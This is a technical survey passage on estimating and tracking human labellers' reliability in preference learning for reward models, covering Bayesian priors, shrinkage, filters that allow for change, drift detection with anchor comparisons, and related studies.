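- Daniels-Koch and Freedman, in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), gave simulated teachers different areas of expertise in PEBBLE. The learning program received the expertise functions in advance, so the study did not test whether a program could estimate them from the comparisons.
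- Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (2025), train a neural reward and the labellers' expertise together. They assume that nobody reverses their answers, and they use a small set of trusted comparisons to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

Estimating a labeller's expertise on ten topics, with a separate β for each, takes about ten times as many comparisons as estimating a single β to the same precision. A network can estimate expertise by topic from fewer comparisons if we assume that people who are good at one topic are also good at similar ones, but the estimates then depend on that assumption.

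The scale ambiguity also applies to each topic separately. Comparisons can show that one labeller is more reliable than another on legal questions, but not that the whole group is worse at law than at medicine, unless the rewards for the two topics are linked or some of the correct answers are known. Trusted comparisons help only if they cover both topics.

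## Bayesian beliefs about reliability, fixed and changing

BoRaEM, RE-PO and TriTrust each keep one best estimate of a labeller's reliability. An estimate of β = 2 could rest on five comparisons or five thousand, and a Bayesian belief reflects the difference because it gives a probability to every possible value of β. The distribution starts wide and narrows as comparisons come in. A program can also update the belief after each comparison, so it can follow a labeller whose reliability changes.

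### A labeller with no recorded mistakes

If a labeller judges ten anchor comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and gets them all right, the maximum-likelihood estimate of their β is infinite, as it is for any labeller without a recorded mistake. But a labeller with β = 2 would get all ten right 28% of the time, and one with β = 1 about 4% of the time. A program that used the infinite estimate would treat every later choice by this person as certain to be correct.

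The usual remedy is a prior, a belief about β held before the labeller makes any choices. Suppose β was roughly normally distributed among labellers in earlier projects, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives a belief that peaks at β = 1.47 after ten correct answers and at 2.65 after a hundred. The estimate still rises with every correct answer, but by less each time. This prior also leaves a 2% chance that β is negative, so the program can still detect a labeller who reverses their answers.

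The drawback of a prior is that it underestimates exceptionally reliable people. Someone with β = 4 has a 16% chance of getting a hundred such comparisons right in a row, and the program would then estimate their β at 2.65. On hard comparisons, at least, underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it.

### Shrinkage towards the group

A project without earlier data can take the prior from its own labellers, an approach called empirical Bayes. In its simplest form, the program estimates β for each labeller separately and then moves each estimate towards the group's average:

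shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true β across labellers, and V is the sampling variance of one labeller's estimate. A labeller with few comparisons has a large V and therefore a small ω, so the group's average gets more weight.

Shrinkage avoids having to choose between a labeller's own estimate and the group's average. The typical errors below are percentages of the average β, for anchor comparisons at the best gap and true β values that typically differ from the average by 20%:

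| Anchor comparisons | Weight on own estimate | Error of own estimate | Error of group average | Error of shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 48% | 20% | 18% |
| 57 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.90 | 6.7% | 20% | 6.4% |

The program also has to estimate τ². It can do this by subtracting the average V from the variance of the separate estimates. If the result is negative, the labellers differ no more than expected by chance, and the program assigns each of them the group average.

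Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this kind of shrinkage to ratings from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given to language models' answers in PRISM. A shared reward model scored each answer, and a straight line with its own slope and offset converted the score into each person's expected rating. These are the typical errors (root mean squared, in points) on ratings that Raj held out:

| Conversion from reward to rating | Error |
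|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 |

The shrunk lines reduce the error by 8.6% compared with a single line. Fitting people separately accounts for 1.79 points of the 2.19-point reduction, and shrinkage adds the other 0.40. The shrunk line was slightly better than the separate one for 77% of people.

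Raj's slope measures how widely a person spreads their ratings, not how reliable they are. One person may rate a bad answer 40 and a good one 60, and another may rate them 10 and 90, yet both may always know which answer is better. In the slope model, β corresponds to a person's slope divided by the size of their random errors. The offset has no effect on comparisons, because it cancels when one rating is subtracted from another. Yet much of the improvement Raj found comes from the offsets. There was a gain even after the reward model's scores were shuffled, which left only people's general tendency to rate high or low to learn. The slopes added a smaller gain.

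The corrected scores ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly, the same as before. Raj points out that this has to happen, because a line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher. The correction can change only the size of the gap between their scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs did fall by 5.7% on average. The loss hardly changed for the typical pair, so a minority of people accounted for the gain. PEBS therefore supports shrinkage as a way of estimating individual differences, but doesn't show how much shrinkage would improve estimates of β.

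### A prior on the lapse rate

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, put a prior on how often each labeller guesses. Their method, BBQ, uses the lapse model with a separate lapse rate, 1 − w, for each labeller. It alternates between two steps:

1. For each choice, it computes the probability that the choice was informed and not a guess. If p is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the choice, this is w·p / (w·p + (1 − w)/2).
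2. It re-estimates each labeller's w from these probabilities, and the items' rewards from the choices weighted by them.

For a labeller whose w is currently 0.8, the first step gives:

| Bradley-Terry probability of the choice | Probability that it was informed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |

When two items are equally good, a labeller's choice between them does not change the estimate of that labeller's reliability. A choice that is very unlikely under the reward model counts almost entirely as a guess.

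The prior on w is a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1 (the name has nothing to do with β). It has the effect of adding imaginary comparisons to the real ones. Suppose the prior adds ten comparisons, eight of them informed, and a labeller has made four choices, each with a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.9. The prior lowers the estimate of w from 1 to 0.83. After a hundred such choices, the estimate rises to 0.96.

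Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on human comparisons of language models' answers and of compressed images. In one dataset, collected from unscreened labellers, the reference image should rank first because the alternatives are compressed. BBQ ranked it first, but Crowd-BT and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without labeller reliability did not. All three methods agreed on the best item in every other dataset. This fits the pattern that estimating reliability helps when labellers are unscreened, but it is a single case, and the test used Google Research's implementation of Crowd-BT, which simplifies the original method.

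For the rest of the evaluation, Aczel and colleagues had no true ranking, so they drew random resamples of each dataset and checked how well the resulting rankings matched the one from the full data. This measures stability but not accuracy, because a method with a consistent bias can be very stable.

Priors matter most when a project splits its data finely. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand emotion, estimates each annotator's reliability separately for each emotional dimension and each perspective from which the annotator judges the emotion. Each estimate uses only part of an annotator's comparisons, so each gets a Beta prior. The paper describes the results as estimates that depend on the model and the task, not as measurements of anyone's accuracy.

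### When no reward explains the choices

The beliefs so far concern β alone. A joint belief gives a probability to each combination of a reward and a β, and it can reveal a problem that separate beliefs about the reward and β would miss. If every candidate reward fits a person's choices only with a low β, the person may care about something that none of the candidates includes.

Suppose a program considers two rewards, one that counts only accuracy and one that counts only tone, and two values of the labeller's reliability β, 2 and 0, and gives all four combinations equal probability. A labeller then judges 20 pairs in which the answers differ by 1 in accuracy and by 1 in tone. If the labeller picks the more accurate answer 18 times and the one with the better tone 10 times, the combination of accuracy and β = 2 gets more than 99% of the probability. If the labeller instead judges by brevity,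 which is unrelated to accuracy and tone, and picks the more accurate answer 10 times and the one with the better tone 10 times, the probability of β = 0 rises above 99.9%, while the two rewards stay at one half each. The program has learned only one thing about the reward, that neither candidate explains these choices.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed this idea for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The robot's candidate rewards were weighted combinations of three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues gave all the weight vectors the same length, since β would otherwise have no fixed scale. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to demonstrate how it should move, and the robot updated its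 joint belief after each demonstration. The results depended on what the people were trying to show:

- When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right reward with a high β. Two demonstrations came too close to the laptop, and they lowered the most probable β for all twelve together from about 100 to about 1.
- When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, all the candidate rewards ended up about equally probable, with a low β.
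- When they did the same from a different starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot then concluded, with a high β, that these people wanted to protect the laptop.
- When they kept the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured dropping to table height at once. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, but all twelve together pointed to the right feature.

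A low β can mean that a feature is missing. But β can be high even then, because a feature that usually goes along with the missing one can take its place.

In a second study, Bobu and colleagues asked another twelve people to correct the arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot estimated β from how efficiently each push changed the features in its model, and learned less from pushes with a low β. Its errors were significantly smaller than with a fixed β on tasks where it lacked the relevant feature, although estimating β could not teach it that feature, and there was no difference on tasks where it had the feature. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning, but did not find that the robot completed the task any closer to how they wanted.

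Preference comparisons give weaker signals of this kind than demonstrations do. A demonstration is a choice among many possible paths, so a single one can look wrong under every candidate reward. A comparison has only two options, and as long as they differ in some feature, one of the candidate rewards will usually explain the choice. A missing feature therefore shows up only over many comparisons. Comparing labellers also helps. If one person has a low β under every reward, that person may be careless or have unusual values, but if everybody does, the problem is more likely to be in the reward model.

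### Updating a belief after each choice

Most of the work on following β over time comes from robots that predict where people will walk or drive. The method carries over directly to comparisons. Let a program consider three values of β, each with a probability of one third, and suppose that the labeller picks the worse item at a known gap of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities in the fourth column:

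| β | Before | Chance of the mistake | After | After allowing for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.438 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.371 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.056 |

Used alone, this update assumes that β never changes. The order of the choices then makes no difference, and a mistake made a year ago counts as much as one made today.

The last column adds a step between one comparison and the next. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write it as

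next belief = (1 − ε) × updated belief + ε × starting belief.

This amounts to assuming that, with probability ε, the labeller's β has been redrawn from the starting belief. The table uses ε = 0.1, which more than doubles the probability of β = 4. More generally, the step can assign a separate probability to each possible change. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) does this to track whether a language model's reasoning is heading towards success. For labellers, these probabilities could make getting tired more likely than suddenly recovering.

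### Fifty correct answers, then guessing

The extra step makes little difference after one comparison, but after a long run of similar answers it determines how quickly a program detects a change. Suppose β is either 2 or 0, with equal probability at the start, and every comparison has a gap of 2. A labeller with β = 2 is then right 98.2% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of β = 2 by 1.96, and each mistake divides them by 28.

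A labeller gets 50 comparisons right and then starts to answer at random. After the first 50 answers, a program that assumes a constant β puts the odds that the labeller is careful rather than guessing at about 450 trillion to one. Half of the later answers are wrong, so each pair of them divides the odds by about 14 on average. The odds take about 25 random answers to return to even, and until then the program treats guesses as careful judgements.

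If the program instead assumes a 2% chance that β switches between the two values before each comparison, the probability of β = 2 never rises above 98%, however long the run of correct answers. (With equal starting probabilities, this assumption is the formula above with ε = 0.04.) The first mistake then lowers the probability to 46%. A second mistake lowers it to 3% if it comes immediately, or to 10% if two correct answers come in between. Someone who answers at random makes two mistakes in about four answers, so the program needs roughly three or four answers to detect the change, instead of 25.

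The drawback of allowing for change is that the program gives less weight to older answers. A labeller who is still careful slips about once in 55 comparisons at this gap, and each slip briefly raises the estimated probability that the labeller is answering at random. It takes four correct answers to bring the probability of β = 2 back above 90%. A smaller switching probability makes the estimate less sensitive to single mistakes but slower to reflect a real change. At 0.1%, one mistake after a long correct run leaves the probability of β = 2 at 95%, and a second mistake immediately afterwards lowers it to 38%. The switching probability should therefore reflect how often labellers change, which a project would have to estimate from its own data.

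A program that learns the reward with a fixed β can't attribute more random choices to a less reliable labeller, so it underestimates the reward gap, as a pooled fit does when half the labellers guess. For example, if the true gap is 2 and the labeller makes 50 careful choices and 50 random ones on the same pair, a program that assumes β = 2 throughout estimates a gap of about 0.53. Distinguishing a smaller gap from a less reliable labeller requires other data, such as anchor comparisons.

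### Tests on people walking

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a belief about β to help a small drone avoid people. The drone predicted a person's path by assuming they would walk towards a known goal, with β setting how closely they kept to the direct route. It kept a probability for each of about ten values of β and updated the probabilities with every observed movement. Between updates, it evened them out slightly, so that older observations gradually lost influence.

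Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the drone's confidence in its model rather than as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a puddle of spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but a drone whose model omits the puddle can fit the detour only with a low β. It then predicts a wider range of possible paths and keeps more distance.

The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. It compared the changing β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10:

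- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three versions were about equally safe and fast.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the version with a changing β almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed versions came closer to the person, and they also took longer to reach their destination.
- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the changing β saved several seconds.

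The fixed values were deliberately extreme, so the experiment doesn't show that tracking β beats a well-chosen constant. Fisac and colleagues also didn't compare versions with and without the smoothing between updates, which would have shown separately the benefit of allowing for change. They replayed recordings of people, so the people could not react to the drone.

Nakamura and Bansal applied the same idea to cars. Their program updates the probabilities of a low and a high β, and widens its predictions of another driver's steering and acceleration when the low value becomes more probable. In one simulation, the other driver made an unexpected U-turn. With the changing β, the automated car detected the danger two seconds earlier and stopped in time, while the version without it crashed.

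### How long detection takes

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly such a belief can change. They treat the belief as the state of a dynamical system, which each observation of the person changes, and calculate how many observations it takes to reach a target belief. In one application, a robot in a bookshop expects a person to walk to the door and considers only β = 1 and β = 0. The target is a 90% probability of β = 0, at which point the robot has recognised that its model doesn't explain the person's movements.

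When the robot started from equal probabilities, the shortest possible detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person stood. This is two to six observations, since the robot made one every 0.45 seconds. Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where a person could walk directly away from it, and slowest in a cramped corner, where every free path could also have led to the door. Detection took longer when the robot began with more confidence in its model.

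These are best-case times, because the calculation assumes that the person moves in whatever way would correct the robot's belief fastest. With real people, the correction will usually take longer. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more cautious in cramped places, and that one that replans more slowly than the best-case time cannot react soon enough.

For comparisons, a small reward gap plays the part of the cramped corner. The following table applies the same target to a labeller, again with β = 1 or β = 0 and equal probabilities at the start. The best case is an unbroken series of mistakes. The last column shows roughly how many answers it takes if the labeller really does answer at random, so that half of them are correct:

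| Reward gap | Fewest answers | Answers from someone choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

A labeller who sees only close pairs could therefore guess for a long time before the belief reflected it. These figures also assume that the gaps are known. Detection would take longer if the gaps came from a reward model that was still being trained.

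### From movements to comparisons

Robots that track β observe movements many times a second (about 235 in the motion-capture system of Fisac and colleagues), while a labeller may need minutes to compare two long answers. A program could still use the same method for labellers. After each comparison, it would calculate the reward gap from the current reward model, update its belief about that labeller's β, and apply the switching step before the labeller's next comparison. Fisac and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which the robot updates its belief about β using its current best estimate of the person's goals or walking speed. They also suggest re-estimating those quantities when β falls.

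No published work appears to apply such a filter to each labeller's preference comparisons, although there may be close relatives for tasks in which people sort items into classes. Several methods come close. Gupta and Narayanan let a labeller's flip probability vary with the pair, but not with time. *E³mo-Bench* re-estimates its annotators' reliability at regular intervals, but it doesn't model change, and each new estimate uses all of an annotator's comparisons, including the old ones.

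Some methods described as dynamic also assume that a worker's reliability is constant. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, model workers who sort items into classes, and write that a worker's quality evolves over time. After each item, their program updates a Beta belief about the worker's accuracy and uses the result as the prior for the next item. Because no step between these updates allows for change, the final estimate is the same as if the program had counted all the worker's correct answers at the end. Suppose a worker gets 100 two-way choices right and then guesses on 20 more, getting 10 of them right. With a weak prior worth two imaginary answers, one right and one wrong, the program estimates the worker's accuracy at 91%, although it has been 50% for the last 20 items. Yang and colleagues designed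 the method to be fast, and the program needs to read each label only once.

The same gap can appear in work on movement. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) keep a joint belief over a person's goal and β, and compute predictions 125 times a second. They want the robot to cope with people who suddenly stop to check their phones, and they describe goal and β as a hidden Markov model, which lets both change between observations. But their update formula is plain Bayes' rule, with no switching step. Unless the program adds one, the robot would be slow to notice a change of mind after a person had walked in one direction for a long time, even with fast computation.

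## What data shows that a labeller's reliability has changed

Suppose a labeller picks the better of two responses 88% of the time in January and 73% of the time in March. The logit has fallen from 2 to 1, but it is a product of two factors that can both change over time:

logit(t) = β(t)·d(t).

A labeller's choices may have changed because the labeller became less careful, which halved β; because the responses became more alike, which halved the reward gap; or because the labeller changed their mind about what makes a response good. If each pair is new and only one person judges it, the choices fit all three explanations equally well. Telling these explanations apart requires repeated pairs and judgments from other labellers.

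### The traces of different changes

Take a labeller with β = 1 who judges responses by accuracy, and three pairs with reward gaps of 8, 2 and 0.5. The labeller judges each pair many times in January and again in March. The table shows how often they pick the more accurate response in March, depending on what has changed:

| Change since January | Gap of 8 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
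| None | 99.97% | 88% | 62% |
| β has fallen to 0.5 | 98% | 73% | 56% |
| The labeller answers 20% of comparisons at random | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| The labeller also values brevity | 99.9% | 95% | 38% |

In the last row, the more accurate response gains 1 for brevity in the middle pair and loses 1 in the other two.

When a labeller's β falls, all of their logits shrink by the same factor. If β halves, for example, logits of 8, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 1 and 0.25. Other labellers who judge the same pairs choose as they did before.

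Lapses reduce the logits most on easy pairs. The logits fall to 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, from the easiest pairs to the hardest, which are 27%, 71% and 79% of the January values.

A change in the labeller's reward moves the logits by unequal amounts and can reverse the sign of some of them, whereas a change in β reverses preferences only if β becomes negative, and then it reverses all of them. The reward also changes when a labeller is still learning what is good, like the person in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. That labeller's logits should gradually approach the pattern of experienced labellers' logits.

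The pairs can change too. As training improves the policy, both responses to a prompt tend to be good, so new pairs have smaller gaps. Every labeller's logits then shrink on new pairs but stay the same on repeated ones. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) describes a similar problem with automatic labelling rules. A rule that recognises birds by their wings becomes less accurate if bats become more common in the data, even though the rule hasn't changed. The paper notes that many different explanations fit the rules' votes when the true labels are unknown.

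### Relative drift and common drift

The results about ratios of β carry over to drift if we treat "labeller 1 in January" and "labeller 1 in March" as two different labellers. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 have logits of 2.0 and 1.0 on one pair in January, and both have a logit of 0.6 on a different pair in March. Within each month the gap is the same for both people, so it cancels:

β₁/β₂ = 2.0/1.0 = 2 in January and 0.6/0.6 = 1 in March.

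Labeller 1's β has therefore halved relative to labeller 2's, although no pair appeared in both months. The same division identifies relative drift between any two labellers across any two periods, provided that within each period they label some of the same pairs and share a reward.

Overlap within periods cannot identify drift common to all labellers, because the scale ambiguity applies to each period separately. Each period can have its own common factor, so any shared history of rises and falls in β fits the data equally well. In the example, labeller 1's β may have halved while labeller 2's stayed constant, labeller 2's may have doubled while labeller 1's stayed constant, or labeller 1's may have fallen to a quarter of its earlier value and labeller 2's to half.

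An anchor comparison removes this ambiguity. If the same pair appears in both months and its gap has not changed, a labeller's March logit on it divided by their January logit equals β(March)/β(January), whatever the size of the gap. Suppose labeller 2 judges the January pair again in March and still has a logit of 1.0. Then labeller 2 has not changed, labeller 1's β has halved, and the gap in the new pair is 60% of the gap in the old one. A single anchor is enough in principle, because the ratios between labellers in each month then show how much everyone else has changed.

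Fitting one constant reward function to the data from both months has a similar effect, because the features shared by January's and March's responses link the two periods. But this assumes, rather than shows, that the reward has no common drift. If everybody came to care half as much about every feature, the fitted β would fall even though reliability had not changed, and repeated pairs would not help to distinguish the two.

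If nine of ten labellers keep the same reliability ratios to one another and only the tenth changes relative to them, the tenth may have drifted, or the other nine may have changed together, for example because they read new instructions that the tenth missed. Anchors can distinguish these cases as long as the instructions don't change the anchors' gaps.

### How many comparisons it takes to detect a change

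The precision formula for anchor comparisons also gives the cost of detecting drift. Take an anchor on which the labeller's logit is 2.4 in January, so that they choose correctly 92% of the time. If β halves, the logit falls to 1.2 and the accuracy to 77%. A comparison carries 0.439 units of information about β, on the relative scale, in January and 0.256 in March. With n comparisons in each month, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two β is

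√((1/0.439 + 1/0.256)/n) ≈ √(6.18/n).

Halving β changes this logarithm by log 2, or 0.693. That equals two standard errors when n is about 52, so detecting the change takes about 52 comparisons before it and 52 after. The labeller would typically make about 4 mistakes in the first set and 12 in the second.

With this many comparisons, a project would still miss about half of all real halvings, because the estimated change falls short of the true one as often as it exceeds it. Detecting 80% of them takes about 104 comparisons in each period. Smaller changes and closer pairs are much more expensive:

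| Change in β | Logit before the change | Comparisons in each period, at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 2.4 | 52 |
| Falls by a quarter | 2.4 | 230 |
| Falls by a tenth | 2.4 | 1,650 |
| Falls by half | 0.5 | 680 |

The last row is closer to the situation in late training, when the policy produces pairs of similar quality.

Gradual changes are also harder to detect. If β falls steadily to half its initial value during a session, it averages 87.5% of the initial value in the first half of the session and 62.5% in the second. Detecting this difference would take about 190 anchors in each half.

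If one comparison in 20 is an anchor, a labeller has to make 2,080 comparisons to provide 52 anchors before a change and 52 after it. Many labellers never make that many. Drift that all labellers share takes fewer comparisons from each labeller to detect, because everyone's anchors count towards the same estimate. If 40 labellers all became half as reliable, two anchors from each of them in each period would provide roughly enough data.

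### Collecting data that can show drift

These arguments suggest a practical design:

1. Record a permanent code for each labeller and the time of each choice. Also record the items' positions on the screen and the versions of the policy and the instructions.
2. Set aside a fixed collection of anchor pairs, and do not replace them as the policy improves. Most should be pairs that labellers get right about 92% of the time. Some should be very easy, to reveal lapses, and some should set accuracy against brevity or tone, to reveal a change in the reward.
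3. Mix the anchors with new pairs in random order throughout the project. If everybody judged the hardest pairs last, tiredness and difficulty would have the same effect on the data.
4. Give some of the new pairs in each period to several labellers, so that relative drift is visible even between anchors.
5. Record how long each choice took.

The analysis can then start with the anchors. If everyone's logits are stable on the anchors but shrinking on new pairs, the new pairs are harder. If one labeller's anchor logits all shrink by the same factor, that labeller's β has fallen. If they change by different factors, the very easy anchors show whether lapses are responsible, and any reversed preferences suggest that the labeller's reward has changed.

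A labeller who recognises an anchor pair may repeat their earlier choice from memory, which would hide a decline in reliability. A large collection of pairs reduces this risk because each person rarely sees the same pair twice, and other people's choices can still link the pairs. The gap between the two answers in a pair can also change for reasons unrelated to any labeller. For example, an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president will be out of date once someone else takes office, and labellers will then be right to stop choosing it.

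### Declines within a session

The best evidence that individuals' reliability can change within hours comes from image labelling. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small images into ten classes, such as cats and ships. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the last 100, and found that it had fallen by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers.

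About 51 people labelled each image, and others stayed accurate on the images where these 18 did badly, so the images had not become harder. This is an example of the overlap argument, which is easier to apply here because the correct classes are known.

Chance explains little of the result for typical workers. If all 2,571 workers had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, about one of them would lose more than ten points by chance. Measured accuracy fluctuates more for less accurate workers, and a worker with a constant accuracy of 80% would show such a drop about 3% of the time. A few of the 18 may therefore not have changed.

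Mou and colleagues describe three of these workers in detail, and each changed in a different way:

- Worker 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply.
- Worker 1004 fell to an accuracy of about 15% around images 100 to 120 and then recovered completely.
- Worker 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

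Nine of the 18 workers, including 1004 and 54, passed the dataset's attention checks. Each session had only ten checks, so a lapse of 20 images would contain about one. Comparing the two halves of a session would also have missed worker 1004's lapse if it had started ten images earlier, because it would have lowered accuracy in both halves about equally. The count of 18 workers, 0.7% of the total, therefore includes only people with a large net decline, not everyone whose attention wandered.

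Professionals can also become less reliable during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. In another study, by Vosshenrich and colleagues, junior radiologists' reports became less similar to the final versions over the working day, with some recovery around midday. But when Mou and colleagues converted this second pattern to a realistic range of accuracies, the changes were too small to affect their system's decisions, so they amplified the changes for their experiment.

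That system decides whether to classify an image itself or leave it to a person. With simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of the three workers above, a version that took time into account was 0.9 to 3.5 points more accurate than one that ignored it. Most of this gain came from learning the curve in training. Withholding all information about whether the person's recent answers were correct reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A new labeller's curve is not known in advance, so a project would have to rely on the labeller's recent answers.

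### Stability over months

Over longer periods, workers seem remarkably stable. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied people who did small jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, during projects that lasted between three and nine months. They measured how accurate people were at the beginning and end of their time on a job, for everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks:

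| Job | People | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking those answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Hata and colleagues judged accuracy by the majority vote of three workers, so the figures in the table might not show a decline in standards that all workers shared. But they also sent 15,000 old items to new workers six months later, and the new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time. The repeated items work like anchor items in a test. The comparison shows almost no common drift in the group's verdicts, but it provides little information about any individual worker.

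One explanation for the stability is that people leave instead of getting worse. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues rejected work if the person's accuracy on attention checks fell below a threshold of 96% for some workers and 70% for others. Average accuracy was 93% to 95% in every group, with no significant difference between groups. But when workers could see their score and the threshold was 96%, 200 out of 267 stopped after falling below it. The table above also leaves out anyone who got tired and quit before finishing 100 tasks.

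A labeller's measured accuracy can stay constant while their effort falls. People who described images used slightly less varied language over time, with the share of distinct two-word phrases falling from 82.4% to 78.4%. A few ended up writing generic sentences that fitted almost any picture, but their measured accuracy did not fall because the sentences were factually correct. A labeller who compares responses could similarly start to pick the longer one every time and remain accurate on pairs in which it is better. Only anchors in which the shorter response is better would reveal the change.

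A person's accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks (about 70 questions and answers) predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 points. Assuming that everyone performed at the group's average gave an error of 6.9 points.

The findings of Hata and colleagues and of Mou and colleagues are compatible. A lapse of 20 images hardly affects an average over months, and only a small minority of people declined sharply within a session. For image tasks, a constant β that allows for occasional short lapses may therefore describe most people better than a β that drifts steadily. Neither study had people compare long responses, which requires more concentration and has no answer key.

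### What response times add

Response times can help explain a change in accuracy. *ResponseRank* uses them to estimate how strong a preference is, assuming that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are generally faster than others, it compares times only within a group, such as one labeller's choices or one session. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model to do equally well.

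The simulations gave each group a constant speed, but real people speed up with practice. The workers who checked answers for Hata and colleagues took 4.5 seconds per answer at first and less than 3.4 later, without becoming less accurate. A program that ranked all of one person's choices by response time would wrongly treat the later ones as stronger preferences. Comparing times only within a session would avoid most of this error.

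Response times alone can't show a loss of reliability, because a labeller may be faster without being more careless, or may slow down because the pairs get harder. If someone speeds up and also makes more mistakes on the anchors, they may be rushing. If they slow down and make more mistakes, tiredness is a more likely explanation.

### Models of changing accuracy

Researchers have modelled changing accuracy for years, mostly in tasks where people sort items into classes. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) represents each person's accuracy with a set of weighted guesses. After each label, the program raises the weight of the guesses that fit it well. Between labels, it moves the guesses by small random steps to allow for drift. The paper reports that the method followed people's true accuracy quite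 well without any known answers. Small steps suit gradual change better than a sudden collapse like worker 454's.

*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) likewise tracks contributors over time, in projects where each provides little data. Both methods infer the true class by combining several people's labels of the same item, which isn't possible when preference data have only one label per pair.

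In *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) instead choose in advance the curve that a worker's reliability follows. In their model, the quality of a worker's answers is proportional to the worker's attention, which depends on how many tasks they have completed. An ordinary worker's attention rises to a peak and then falls, following a Poisson distribution. An expert's attention follows a Gaussian curve, and a spammer's stays flat. Tu and colleagues report more accurate combined labels on three real datasets and a partly simulated one, and say that attention mattered mainly for ordinary workers.

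This is weak evidence that attention follows such a curve. A single peak cannot describe worker 1004, who lapsed and then recovered. The formula also computes attention from a task's index number, which the paper states does not give the order in which people did the tasks. A better fit therefore does not show that anyone's attention changed over time.

### Attributing every change to the reward

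For language models, the best-developed method assumes that people's preferences change and their reliability does not. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward of a response y to a prompt x depends on the time t:

P(y₁ chosen at time t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t)).

The formula has no parameter for the labeller, so it treats every change in people's choices as a change in the reward. The aim is to train a policy for the preferences people have now, at time T. Son and colleagues do this with non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by

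γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.95, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those ten steps older 0.60, and those fifty steps older 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The method needs timestamps but no labeller identities, and the theory assumes only a limit on the reward's total change.

Discounting old comparisons also discards information. With γ = 0.95 and equally many comparisons at each step, even a very long record carries only as much information as about (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 39 steps of undiscounted data. This loss is reasonable if old preferences are out of date, but if labellers have instead become less reliable, the method gives the most weight to the least reliable comparisons.

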